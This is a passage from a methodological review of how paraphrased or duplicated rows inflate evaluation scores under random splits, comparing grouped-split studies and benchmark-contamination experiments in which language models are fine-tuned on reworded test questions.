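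The raw gains were modest, with AUC rising by 0.013 to 0.026 at 10% duplication for the models most able to memorise. Roth's companion paper, *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), gives a range of 0.004 to 0.024 for effect sizes from 0.37 to 1.11. The gap between logistic regression and the decision tree widened from 0.011 at 5% duplication to 0.064 at 30%. These duplication rates are far below the leakage rate of a typical paraphrased dataset under a random split. If the gain grows roughly in proportion to $L$, a rate near 100% could inflate scores several times as much, although a paraphrase leaks less information than an exact copy.

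In tables, near-copies can leak as much as exact ones. On 777 datasets with a rare class, Roth expanded that class before splitting, either by repeating rows or with SMOTE, a method that creates new rows by interpolating between existing ones. The effect size was 0.56 for repeated rows and 0.55 for SMOTE, which is the closest of these experiments to paraphrasing. The gain from expanding before the split was larger with less data, averaging 0.247 when Roth cut datasets down to 50 rows and 0.069 with 2,000 rows. A model with plenty of other data already does well on unlinked rows, so a copy adds less. Paraphrased datasets often start with very few seeds, which puts them nearer the 50-row end of this range.

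Roth leaves open whether the ranking holds for data other than tables, such as text. The experiments did not include neural networks, so they did not test language models fine-tuned on reworded test questions. Roth predicts that networks without explicit regularisation would gain at least as much as random forests once there are enough duplicates. One result from text fits the ranking. In *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers with Dependency Graphs* (2026), tree-based classifiers lost up to 37 points when the researchers kept each document's rows in one fold, while logistic regression lost 15.

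## Classifier and probe scores under random and grouped splits

Several studies have scored the same data under random and grouped splits to measure how much the random split inflates scores. Scores under the grouped split ranged from no lower to about 29 points lower. The largest drops are the hardest to interpret because the researchers changed other things when they corrected the split.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

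Ideally, the random-split and grouped-split experiments differ only in whether the training set contains paraphrases of the test rows. The model, its settings and its training time should be the same. Tuning on a random validation set can introduce another difference, because it favours settings that help the model memorise. The simplest solution is to fix the settings in advance.

The training sets should also have the same number of rows and seeds, although a grouped split normally trains on fewer seeds. For example, if a dataset has 1,000 families of five rows and 80% of the rows go to training, either split gives 4,000 training rows. These rows come from nearly all 1,000 seeds under a random split, but from only 800 under a grouped split.

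A builder can avoid most of this problem by keeping the test rows fixed and changing the training rows:

1. Set aside 200 of the 1,000 families and pick one row from each as the test set.
2. Train a model on the 4,000 rows of the other 800 families and score it.
3. Remove one row at random from each of those 800 families, and replace the removed rows with the 800 unused rows of the test families.
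4. Train a new model on this second set of 4,000 rows and score it on the same test rows.

The second model still learns from every seed the first model had, so any gain beyond random variation comes from the relatives of the test rows. Repeating the procedure for each fifth of the families gives 1,000 test rows instead of 200.

Class balance matters because some scores, including F1, depend on how common each class is in the test set. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their company's detector of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to hijack an AI assistant. They pooled 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks, some containing only attacks and others only harmless prompts. They ran five-fold cross-validation twice, once with ordinary stratified folds and once with near-duplicates kept together. At first they did not balance the grouped folds by label,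 so the share of attacks varied between folds, and the gap in F1 between the two runs reflected that imbalance as well as any leakage. They now use a method that keeps groups whole and the share of attacks nearly constant across folds.

Goehausen and Sousa do not report the size of the gap, so their paper is not evidence that the leak was small. Their random-label control could not have detected a leak, because they shuffled the labels and compared them with the detector's existing predictions without retraining it. Those predictions would match shuffled labels only by chance, however much the detector had memorised.

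Scores from random and grouped splits should also be compared on the same kind of test rows. A random split of an expanded dataset tests mostly on paraphrases, but researchers who fix the split often test only on originals, which may be easier or harder.

### Large drops after a corrected split

In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) examined studies that had predicted premature birth almost perfectly from recordings of electrical activity in the uterus. Some of these studies had oversampled the rarer class before splitting the data. When Vandewiele and colleagues split the data before oversampling, the near-perfect results disappeared.

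*Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* describes the same mistake in a more recent study of US health survey answers. The critics rebuilt the study's procedure on about 307,000 survey records, applying SMOTE-ENN to all of them before setting aside 30% for testing. SMOTE-ENN adds synthetic rows with SMOTE, as in Roth's experiments, then deletes rows whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. When the critics split the records first and resampled only the training rows, every classifier scored much lower, and the gap between a nearest-neighbour classifier and the others closed.

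Leakage may not explain the whole drop in that case. Applying SMOTE-ENN to the whole dataset before splitting it also removes hard cases from the test set and makes its classes more equal in size, so the original test would have been easier even without leakage.

The largest drop for text comes from Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*. They classify long social media posts. In what they call the traditional approach, researchers cut the posts into chunks, repeat some chunks to even out the classes, and only then split the chunks into training and test sets. Chunks of the same post, or copies of the same chunk, can then end up in both sets. Hammad and Rababah instead split the posts 80/20 before cutting them up, and repeated chunks only in the training set. According to Boulila and colleagues, this lowered their macro-F1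 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) from about 0.96 to 0.67.

Besides changing the split, the correction removed repeated chunks from the test set, which left its classes at their natural sizes. The corrected scores also apply to whole posts, with the model's outputs averaged over each post's chunks. Natural class sizes probably lowered the score and averaging probably raised it, so the split alone could account for more or less than 29 points.

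The Reddit corpus of Boulila and colleagues shows how much class balance can matter when comparing splits. They report an F1 close to 1 for the schizophrenia class when altered copies of its 500 original posts fell on both sides of the split. When they kept each post and its copies on one side and tested only on original posts, F1 was between 0.62 and 0.77 (±0.08). But schizophrenia posts made up 3,500 of the 26,228 test rows under the random split and only 75 of 22,380 under the grouped split.

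Suppose a classifier finds every schizophrenia post and mislabels one in every thousand other posts as schizophrenia. On the random test set it makes 3,500 correct detections and about 23 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.997. On the grouped test set it makes 75 correct detections and about 22 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.87. Its F1 would therefore drop by about 13 points even if there were no leakage.

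If class balance did lower the scores that much, another 10 to 25 points would remain unexplained. Leakage probably accounts for many of them, but two other changes may have contributed. The training set contained 350 original schizophrenia posts and their copies instead of rows from all 500 families, and the test set changed from almost all altered posts to all original ones.

A small leak had no visible effect in the same study. After grouping by family, Boulila and colleagues found 199 test posts that still closely resembled training or validation posts in wording or meaning. Removing them changed the macro-F1 of their best combination of models from 0.8436 to 0.8440. These posts made up less than 1% of the test set, so even a 40-point advantage on them would have added less than 0.4 points to an average score.

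### Repeated purchase descriptions

Gupta came much closer to a fair comparison. The task is to assign each purchase a code from a standard four-level product taxonomy. In the California collection, the broadest level has 56 categories and the finest 13,399. Gupta compared a random split with one that keeps all rows with matching text in the same set. Both splits put about a fifth of the rows in the test set. Every model had the same settings under both splits and trained on at most 200,000 rows.

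Gupta tested three simple classifiers based on word counts at four levels on two collections. In all 24 comparisons, the score was higher under the random split than under the grouped split, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. Gupta also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with 67 million parameters. Its score was lower under the grouped split, by 3.4 points on the California data and 4.1 on Washington's purchases from Amazon.

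As a check, Gupta scored a rule that ignores the text and always predicts the most common code. This rule cannot benefit from a leak, yet its score under the random split ranged from 2.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher than under the grouped split. The mix of codes therefore differed somewhat between the two test sets. This difference makes an inflation of about a point uncertain, but is unlikely to account for the larger ones. Gupta ran each comparison only once, so the results do not show how much DistilBERT's scores would vary between training runs.

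The leak also affected which model looked best. On the Washington data, a nearest-neighbour classifier and DistilBERT scored 87.5% and 87.1% under the random split, but 79.5% and 83.0% under the grouped split. A team relying on the random split might have decided that DistilBERT was not worth the extra computing power. On the California data, DistilBERT's lead over the nearest-neighbour classifier grew from 0.7 points under the random split to 5.9 points under the grouped split.

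Gupta also scored repeated and new descriptions separately within the random test set, but the gap between the two scores is a poor estimate of inflation. On the California data at the finest level, a naive Bayes classifier got 56.0% of repeated descriptions right and 31.9% of new ones. Its overall score of 45.9% was 14 points above its score on new descriptions, but it fell only 5.1 points under the grouped split.

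The likely reason is that the unlinked rows in a random test set come mostly from small families, which here are unusual purchases that are harder to classify. A grouped test set contains both common and rare descriptions, all new to the model. This difference in test rows is a better explanation than Gupta's suggestion that grouping also leaves a more varied training set, because for a given number of rows, a random draw should on average include at least as many distinct descriptions as a grouped one.

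Gupta's commercial product provides a rough check on these figures. It looks up each purchase in a customer's existing records and uses a classifier only when it finds no match. In one month, reviewers at three organisations accepted 351 of the classifier's 1,084 suggestions, or 32.4%. That is close to the 31.9% for new descriptions and well below naive Bayes's 40.8% under the grouped split. A grouped score may therefore still overstate the accuracy of a classifier that handles only unusual items.

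However, this agreement may be partly luck. The organisations each used their own product categories, their acceptance rates differed by about nine points, and a reviewer's acceptance is not quite the same as a correct code. Gupta also points out that no independent party checked the figures.

### Near-duplicate photographs with a fixed test set

Lobandi and colleagues kept the test images fixed, much as in the four-step procedure above. They first trained an image classifier without any near-duplicates of the test images, then put the near-duplicates back into training, which raised the leakage rate from 0 to 37%. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when measured against labels from human annotators, but by 3.0 points, or about 8 points for each linked image on average, when measured against labels that a model had assigned to the same test images.

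The training labels also came from a model, which tends to give near-duplicates the same label, right or wrong. A classifier that has memorized a training image can therefore reproduce the model's label for a near-duplicate in the test set, including any mistake. That mistake counts as correct if the test labels come from the same model, but not if they come from people.

The classifier's score on the human labels also had little room to improve. The vision-language model that supplied the training labels agreed with the annotators on 66.2% of the test images, and the classifier had already reached 64.3% without the near-duplicates. Even if it had memorized the label of every near-duplicate, it would have gained only about two points on the linked images, or 0.7 points overall. The tiny gain on human labels therefore does not show that near-duplicates are harmless when the training labels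 are accurate.

Paraphrased datasets are closer to the case with model-made labels, because the software copies one label to every member of a family. Suppose the language model had turned K3 into a request for a new lid, then paraphrased K3 to make K4, which also asked for a new lid. Both would still have the label "refund". If K4 were in training and K3 in the test set, a model that answered "refund" for K3 would be marked correct for repeating the error. A builder can find such cases by having people relabel the test rows without seeing the original labels.

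### Agent runs and probes

In other data, related rows can have different labels. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) tried to predict which runs by AI agents would fail, where a run is one attempt at a task. One model used only the size of each run, such as its number of steps. Another also used four features describing how the steps depended on each other, and Zhao measured how much these features added to the AUC. Runs of the same task are like a seed family, so a random split can put them in both the training and test sets.

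In a collection of coding attempts by SWE-agent, the extra features added 0.085 to the AUC under ordinary folds. When Zhao kept all runs of a task in the same fold, the features lowered the AUC by 0.011. In tau-bench, a collection in which agents use databases, the gain fell from 0.046 to 0.028. In two other collections with repeated tasks, the gain changed by 0.005 or less. Zhao notes that grouping by task does not test for leakage in the last two collections because they have only one run per task.

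The leakage rate does not explain the difference between SWE-agent and tau-bench. SWE-agent averages 17 runs per task and tau-bench averages four, so under five-fold cross-validation nearly every test run in both has another run of the same task in the training set. But 30 of the 35 SWE-agent tasks had no successful runs, so recognising one of those tasks was enough to predict failure. In tau-bench, four language models each attempted every task once, and one may fail a task that another completes.

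Zhao's result is less certain than the size of the change suggests. Only five SWE-agent tasks had any successful run, so the grouped folds contained very few independent successes. The figures are also gains in AUC from adding the extra features to a baseline that used only run size. If the leak also raised the baseline's AUC, these gains would understate the inflation.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found practically no inflation. They trained linear probes on language models' internal activations to detect when an earlier answer in a multi-step arithmetic problem was wrong. They used 500 base problems, each with a clean version and at least one version containing an error, and tested four language models, one both with and without extended reasoning. Probe AUC was 0.991 to 0.997 under ordinary stratified folds and 0.992 to 0.998 when all versions of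 a problem stayed in one fold. The two scores never differed by more than 0.003.

There was little reason to expect the scores to drop under a grouped split. Every problem has both clean and faulty versions, so recognising the problem does not reveal whether the version in the test set contains an error. Like those of Zolfaghari's probes, the scores were also so close to 1 that a leak could hardly have raised them.

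The grouped folds may also have left similarities between training and test problems. Goel and colleagues generated the 500 problems from 12 templates, an average of about 42 each. All versions of one problem stay together, but problems with the same template and different numbers can still fall on both sides of the split. A probe that relied on the template's wording could therefore do equally well under both splits.

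### The measurements compared

All scores in the table below are on a scale from 0 to 100. A point of AUC is not equivalent to a point of accuracy or F1, so only large differences between rows with different measures mean much. The results from Gupta are for the finest level of the taxonomy.

| Study and data | What linked rows share | Measure | With the leak | Without it | Inflation | What else changed |
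|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammad and Rababah, long posts | Source post | Macro-F1 | about 96 | 67 | about 29 | Class balance, scoring by post |
| Boulila and colleagues, schizophrenia posts | Source post | F1 | near 100 | 62 to 77 | about 20 to 40 | Class balance, source posts in training, type of test row |
| Gupta, California, nearest neighbour | Same text | Accuracy | 43.0 | 34.5 | 8.6 | Distinct texts in training, slight shift in class balance |
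| Gupta, California, naive Bayes | Same text | Accuracy | 45.9 | 40.8 | 5.1 | As above |
| Gupta, California, DistilBERT | Same text | Accuracy | 43.8 | 40.4 | 3.4 | As above |
| Gupta, Washington, nearest neighbour | Same text | Accuracy | 87.5 | 79.5 | 8.0 | As above |
| Gupta, Washington, naive Bayes | Same text | Accuracy | 78.9 | 76.4 | 2.5 | As above |
| Gupta, Washington, DistilBERT | Same text | Accuracy | 87.1 | 83.0 | 4.1 | As above |
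| Lobandi and colleagues, human test labels | Near-identical photograph | Accuracy | under 64.4 | 64.3 | under 0.1 | Slightly more training images with the leak |
| Lobandi and colleagues, model-made test labels | Near-identical photograph | Accuracy | – | – | 3.0 | As above |
| Zhao, SWE-agent | Task | Gain in AUC | 8.5 | −1.1 | 9.6 | Tasks in training |
| Zhao, tau-bench | Task | Gain in AUC | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | Tasks in training |
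| Goel and colleagues, five set-ups | Base problem | AUC | 99.1 to 99.7 | 99.2 to 99.8 | −0.3 to 0.3 | Problems in training |

Gupta rounded each difference after subtracting, so one is 0.1 larger than the rounded scores imply.

### Why the inflation varies so much

The best-supported explanation is that leakage raises scores more when related rows share a label. Recognising a related row is useless when that row may have the opposite label, as in the arithmetic problems, and very useful when every attempt at a task fails. The photograph results also fit this explanation, since the leak raised the score mainly when the test and training labels came from the same source. In a paraphrased dataset, all the rows in a family have the same label, so a model can gain as much as possible from recognising a related row.

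Label agreement only partly explains the inflation, though. In Gupta's California data, buyers often gave the same description different codes, so even a classifier that knew the most common code for every description could get at most 79.4% right at the finest level, compared with 98.4% in the Washington data. Yet the nearest-neighbour classifier's inflation was almost the same in both, at 8.6 and 8.0 points. It did much worse in California on new descriptions as well as repeated ones.

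Task difficulty matters most at the extremes, as with probes whose AUC is already 0.99. Between the extremes, making the task much harder had only a modest effect in Gupta's California results. These results allow a fairly clean test because the rows stay practically the same while the categories become finer. From the broadest level to the finest, inflation rose from 7.0 to 8.6 points for the nearest-neighbour classifier and from 3.9 to 5.1 for naive Bayes, but fell from 3.2 to 1.3 for a classifier that compares each row with the average of each category.

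A small number of seeds probably increases inflation, because a model that has seen few sources does worse on new ones. The largest drops fit this pattern. Boulila and colleagues had 500 original schizophrenia posts, and Zhao had 35 SWE-agent tasks, whereas Gupta's California data contain about 157,000 distinct descriptions. But none of the comparisons in the table varies the number of seeds alone. Roth's experiments on tabular data are better evidence that inflation grows as data shrink, because Roth cut the same datasets down to different sizes.

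Model size is a poor guide to how much a classifier gains from leakage. DistilBERT is by far the largest model in Gupta's comparison, but it gained less than half as much from the California leak as the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no learned parameters. How a model uses individual training rows seems to matter more, as in Roth's ranking of algorithms. Roth also predicts that neural networks can gain at least as much as random forests. Gupta's results don't contradict this, because Gupta tested no random forest and trained DistilBERT for only three passes over the data.

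A better representation of the text can also reduce the gap between repeated and new rows. When Gupta replaced word counts with sentence embeddings, the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on new California descriptions rose from 29.2% to 34.8%. On repeated descriptions it rose only from 53.0% to 53.9%, because word counts can already match identical texts. With paraphrases, the gap might not shrink, because better embeddings would probably help on linked rows too, as they did for the factual questions Lewis and colleagues studied.

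The effect of how closely the variants match is harder to judge. Exact repeats produced less inflation in Gupta's data than altered posts appear to have produced in the Reddit corpus, but the two cases also differ in labels, seeds and class balance. Gupta's grouped split can also put descriptions that differ by a single word on opposite sides. The reported inflation therefore covers only the effect of exact repeats, and a split that also kept near-duplicates together might have lowered the scores further.

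None of the comparisons in the table used text reworded by a language model, but there is a precedent in research on translating English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that the usual datasets contained several English questions for one SQL query. Splitting by question put different wordings of the same request in both the training and test sets, so they proposed splitting by query as well. They also built a simple system that could only reuse query patterns from its training data. Under the usual split, it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets.

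A split by query is a harsher test than a grouped split of the shop's messages would be, because it removes the correct answer from the training set along with the other wordings. With a grouped split, the shop's classifier would still be trained on many refund requests. The drop in a text-to-SQL score is therefore not a good estimate of the inflation in a paraphrased classification dataset. Shared labels and, often, few seeds favour high inflation in such a dataset, but its rows are less alike than Gupta's exact repeats. The comparisons so far do not show how much these differences offset each other.

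## Language models trained on reworded test questions

Research on benchmark contamination covers text reworded by a language model, which those comparisons leave out. To find out whether rewording makes a leaked question harmless, researchers reword test questions, train a language model on the rewordings and test it on the originals. Every original is then a linked test item, and the researchers know exactly which wordings the model trained on, so they can measure how much of the gain from training on one wording carries over to another.

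Training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score because the model recognises particular questions or because it gets better at questions of that kind. Only the gain from recognition is inflation, but many of these studies measure both gains together, because they compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, when it had no practice at the task. A grouped split removes only the benefit of recognition, since the model still practises on other families. To separate the two effects, researchers need test questions from the same benchmark that have no variants in training.

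### Rewording a whole test set

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each test question, and reword it again if a search for shared wording could still match it to the original. For programming tasks, they changed the names, style and implementation. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two families of open models from Meta, on the reworded questions, using versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B).

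The experiments used three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM-8K has school mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 short Python programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of original questions that each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Training data | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No fine-tuning | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| MMLU | Questions and answer options reworded | 82.0 | 85.9 |
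| MMLU | Only the questions reworded | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| MMLU | Questions and answer options in Chinese | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| MMLU | Only the questions in Chinese | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| GSM-8K | No fine-tuning | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| GSM-8K | Problems reworded | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | Tasks reworded, still in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval | Tasks translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
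| HumanEval | Tasks translated into five other programming languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

Every model fine-tuned on exact copies of the test questions scored 100%. Models fine-tuned on reworded copies gained less, but the 13B models still matched GPT-4, the leading model at the time, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval.

The MMLU results suggest that models use whatever part of a question stays fixed. Models trained on Chinese questions with the original English answer options did better than models trained on English questions with reworded options, probably because they recognised the original options. In GSM-8K, models may recognise the numbers in the same way. Yang and colleagues print one reworded problem, about a woman who sells duck eggs, that changes most phrases but keeps every number in the same order.

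The scores before and after fine-tuning are not strictly comparable, because on MMLU and GSM-8K the original models were tested with five worked examples per question and the fine-tuned models with none. Worked examples usually help, so this probably makes the gains look smaller than they were. The training was heavy, with 16 passes over the reworded MMLU questions.

A bigger limitation is that Yang and colleagues reworded the entire test set, which left no untouched questions to show how much the models gained from practice alone. Practice can hardly explain a rise from 14.6% to 86.7%, but it could account for much of a smaller gain, such as the 12 to 13 points from training on C.

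Models that answer questions about images also score higher after training on reworded test questions. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) used GPT-4o to write three paraphrases of each question and kept the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. Models trained on the selected paraphrases still got inflated scores on the original questions.

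### Leaked items compared with untouched ones

*CleanScore* (2026) describes an experiment that separates recognition from practice. The researchers put 100 test items into the fine-tuning data of four small language models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) and kept other items out as controls. They trained the models on the original wording and tested them on both that wording and unseen paraphrases.

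Compared with the controls, leaking an item raised accuracy by 25.2 points on the original wording and by 19.2 points on the new paraphrases. About 76% of the gain carried over to the new paraphrases, although the uncertainty interval runs from 50% to 113%. Gains on the original wording ranged from 12.5 to 46 points across models.

Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on 100 untouched arithmetic items by nine points, whether the items had their original wording or a new one. Without the controls, a comparison of scores before and after fine-tuning would have mixed this loss with the gain from the leak.

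The 19.2-point result comes closest to the gap between linked and unlinked items that determines how much a random split inflates scores. But the researchers leaked the items deliberately, in a concentrated dose, and trained only small models.

### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested larger models on a wider range of tasks. They mainly used Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data, so the researchers could check what the model had already seen. Their procedure was:

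1. Divide a benchmark into two halves, "seen" and "unseen".
2. Copy the questions in the seen half exactly, or make semantic duplicates of them, which have the same content in different wording.
3. Have a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a reasoned solution to each training question.
4. Fine-tune Olmo 3 on the questions and solutions.
5. Test it on the original questions in both halves, and on a second benchmark from a similar field as a control.

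They applied it to three benchmarks, and the semantic duplicates differed from the originals in different ways:

- **MuSR** consists of long stories built from a tree of facts that points to the answer. The researchers used its 250 murder mysteries. They generated new stories from the same tree, or from one with some unimportant branches changed.
- **ZebraLogic** has 1,000 puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid. The researchers paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or substituted new categories, such as shapes for colours.
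- **MBPP** has short Python tasks. The researchers reworded the tasks and wrote different programs to solve them.

All results below come from the paper's second version, dated 10 November 2026. It replaces the figures in the first version (February) and revises some conclusions in an interim text, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026). The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the gap is the seen score minus the unseen score.

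| Benchmark | Training data | Seen | Unseen | Gap | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | – | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 0.6 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New story, same tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | −0.4 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | New story, one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | −0.3 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | New story, several branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | −0.4 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | – | 50.1 |
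| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 3.0 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 | 49.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, new categories | 36.0 | 36.8 | −0.8 | 50.7 |
| ZebraLogic | All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | −0.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | – | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 14.2 | 49.2 |
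| MBPP | Reworded, with new programs | 55.1 | 53.6 | 1.5 | 67.0 |

The gap between the scores on the two halves roughly measures how much a random split would inflate results, because only the seen half has reworded versions in the training data. The measure is rough because the halves may differ in difficulty. On MuSR, for example, Opus 4.5 scored 90.4% on the seen half and 92.8% on the unseen half.

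On MuSR, every kind of duplicate raised the score by about 20 points on both halves. Recognising particular mysteries therefore made little or no difference, even when the model had trained on exact copies. Olmo 3 appears to have learned from the solutions how to work through a MuSR mystery, and its accuracy depended on which model wrote them. It reached about 86% to 87% with solutions by Opus 4.5, which gets 91.6% of the mysteries right, but only 81% to 83% with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which gets 84.0% right.

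Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its own training data that most resembled MuSR questions. This left its score between 65.3% and 68.6%, so training on texts about similar subjects was not enough. However, none of those texts was a MuSR-style mystery, so this fine-tuning did not train the model on the task itself.

On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 11.5 points, but training on paraphrases raised it by only 2.3. That is about the standard error for a score on 500 puzzles, so the paraphrases may not have helped at all. Making all three changes lowered the score by more than eight points on both halves. The researchers tentatively suggest that these changes, which also altered the solutions, made the training puzzles too unlike the test puzzles. New categories also change the answer, so a solution recalled from training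 would use the wrong terms.

Another problem with the ZebraLogic results is that Olmo 3's developer had already trained the model on exact copies of about half the benchmark, including many of the "unseen" puzzles. That earlier training makes the gap between the halves harder to interpret, and it may have left less to gain from another round.

On MBPP, training on exact copies raised the model's score by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, so the model learned mostly about particular tasks. Training on reworded tasks raised the scores by 8.7 and 7.2 points, which means it helped almost as much on unseen tasks as on seen ones. It also raised the score on HumanEval, the control benchmark, by 11.7 points. The interim text suggests that the variety in the reworded data forced the model to generalise.

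Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so gains of seven or eight points are suggestive but not conclusive. Olmo 3's training data already contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP test task.

### 500 duplicates among 10,000 rows

In those experiments, the model trained only on copies or variants of benchmark questions. Real training data contain mostly other material, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a training set with a smaller share of leaked questions. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. For comparison, they trained one model on the original 10,000 examples and another on a set with 500 exact copies in place of the semantic duplicates.

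They chose four duplicates per mystery to match their estimate of how often semantic duplicates of an MBPP task occur in Olmo 3's training data. All 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the rows. The table gives the accuracy of Olmo 3 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family after ten passes over the data.

| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
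|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised scores by 13.2 to 16.9 points on the seen half and by 9.9 to 11.4 points on the unseen half, and all six gains are statistically significant. The gain was 3.3 to 5.5 points larger on the seen half, and this difference is the part attributable to recognising particular mysteries. With only 125 mysteries in each half, a difference that small could be due to chance. For exact copies, the difference was 23 to 32 points.

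These models recognised exact copies very well but barely recognised new versions of the same mystery, if at all. The new versions keep the logic of the original but little of its text, so they are harder to match to it than an ordinary paraphrase. Training on them still gave the models practice at MuSR mysteries, which accounts for most of the gain.

Longer training increased memorisation. Qwen3 trained on exact copies scored 71.9% on the seen half after five passes and 99.2% after ten. The earlier MuSR experiment used only three passes, which may be why exact copies gave no advantage on the seen half there. That experiment also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning might produce effects of a different size.

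The results for semantic duplicates are less stable than they appear from the final scores. After five passes, Olmo 3 had gained nothing on the unseen half. Part of its later advantage arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Also after five passes, Qwen3 had gained 5.2 points on the unseen half but nothing on the seen half, the reverse of what one would expect from a leak. In an earlier set of Qwen3 results, the model trained without duplicates scored 59.2% on the unseen half, while the model trained with them scored 52.0%.

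The interim text also included the conclusion, which the November version no longer has, that paraphrases help with unseen questions more than exact copies do. In this run, Olmo 3 did better on unseen questions with paraphrases, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Qwen3.5 did better on the unseen half with exact copies after five passes, and the Qwen models showed no significant difference after ten.

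### How much of a gain survives rewording

The next table compares the gain from training on reworded or translated questions with the gain from training on exact copies of the same questions. The *CleanScore* experiment instead trained models on the original wording and tested them on paraphrases.

| Study and benchmark | How the two versions differ | Share of the exact-copy gain |
|---|---|---|
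| Spiesberger and colleagues, MuSR | New story with the same or nearly the same logic | 90% to 98% |
| Yang and colleagues, GSM-8K | Reworded | 84% to 93% |
| *CleanScore* | Reworded | 76% |
| Yang and colleagues, MMLU | Questions and options reworded | 67% to 69% |
| Yang and colleagues, HumanEval | Reworded, still in Python | 52% to 70% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, MBPP | Reworded, with new programs | 52% |
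| Spiesberger and colleagues, ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, HumanEval | Translated into C | 19% |

The MuSR, MBPP and ZebraLogic figures are for the seen half in the half-benchmark experiments. All the shares except the one from *CleanScore* include gains from practice as well as recognition, which is why MuSR comes first even though its models recognised almost nothing.

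The share that carries over depends heavily on the task. It is high when a variant keeps the original answer and some distinctive detail, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. It is low when the expected answer takes a different form, as when a model trains on programs in C and then has to write Python. Little carried over for the paraphrased logic puzzles even though their answers did not change, and none of the experiments explains why.

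A paraphrased classification dataset resembles the cases with high transfer in some ways. Close variants such as K1 and K2 share a label and most of their details, though a model may gain less from a distant variant such as K4. But the shop's classifier has so few labels to choose from that it can often classify a new message correctly without having seen a variant of it. Recognizing a variant therefore improves accuracy less than it would on a mathematics problem with countless possible answers.

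The effect of leaked test questions also depends on when a model trains on them. *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* describes experiments in which models of up to 1.6 billion parameters were trained on leaked test questions during pretraining. The effect of even 144 exposures could disappear if the model then trained on more than five times the amount of text recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a common rule for matching the amount of training text to a model's size. Further training of a 7B model gave similar results.

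Fine-tuning experiments may therefore overstate the harm from duplicates scattered through a large pretraining corpus. There is little reason to discount the harm when a paraphrased dataset is split at random, because the related rows are then in the fine-tuning data, which the model is usually trained on last and often several times.

### Familiarity that a grouped split leaves in place

The gains on unseen halves also show a limit of grouped splits. All the duplicates came from the seen half, so the training set contained no duplicates of the unseen questions, just as in a split by family. Accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR still rose by about 20 points in one experiment and 10 to 11 in the other. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain "shallow generalization" when the model does not also improve on related benchmarks.

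Such a gain can make a score misleading, depending on what the score is meant to estimate. If the model will be used on more MuSR mysteries, the improvement is real, and a test on unseen ones measures it correctly. But the score may be far too high as a measure of skill at solving mysteries in general.

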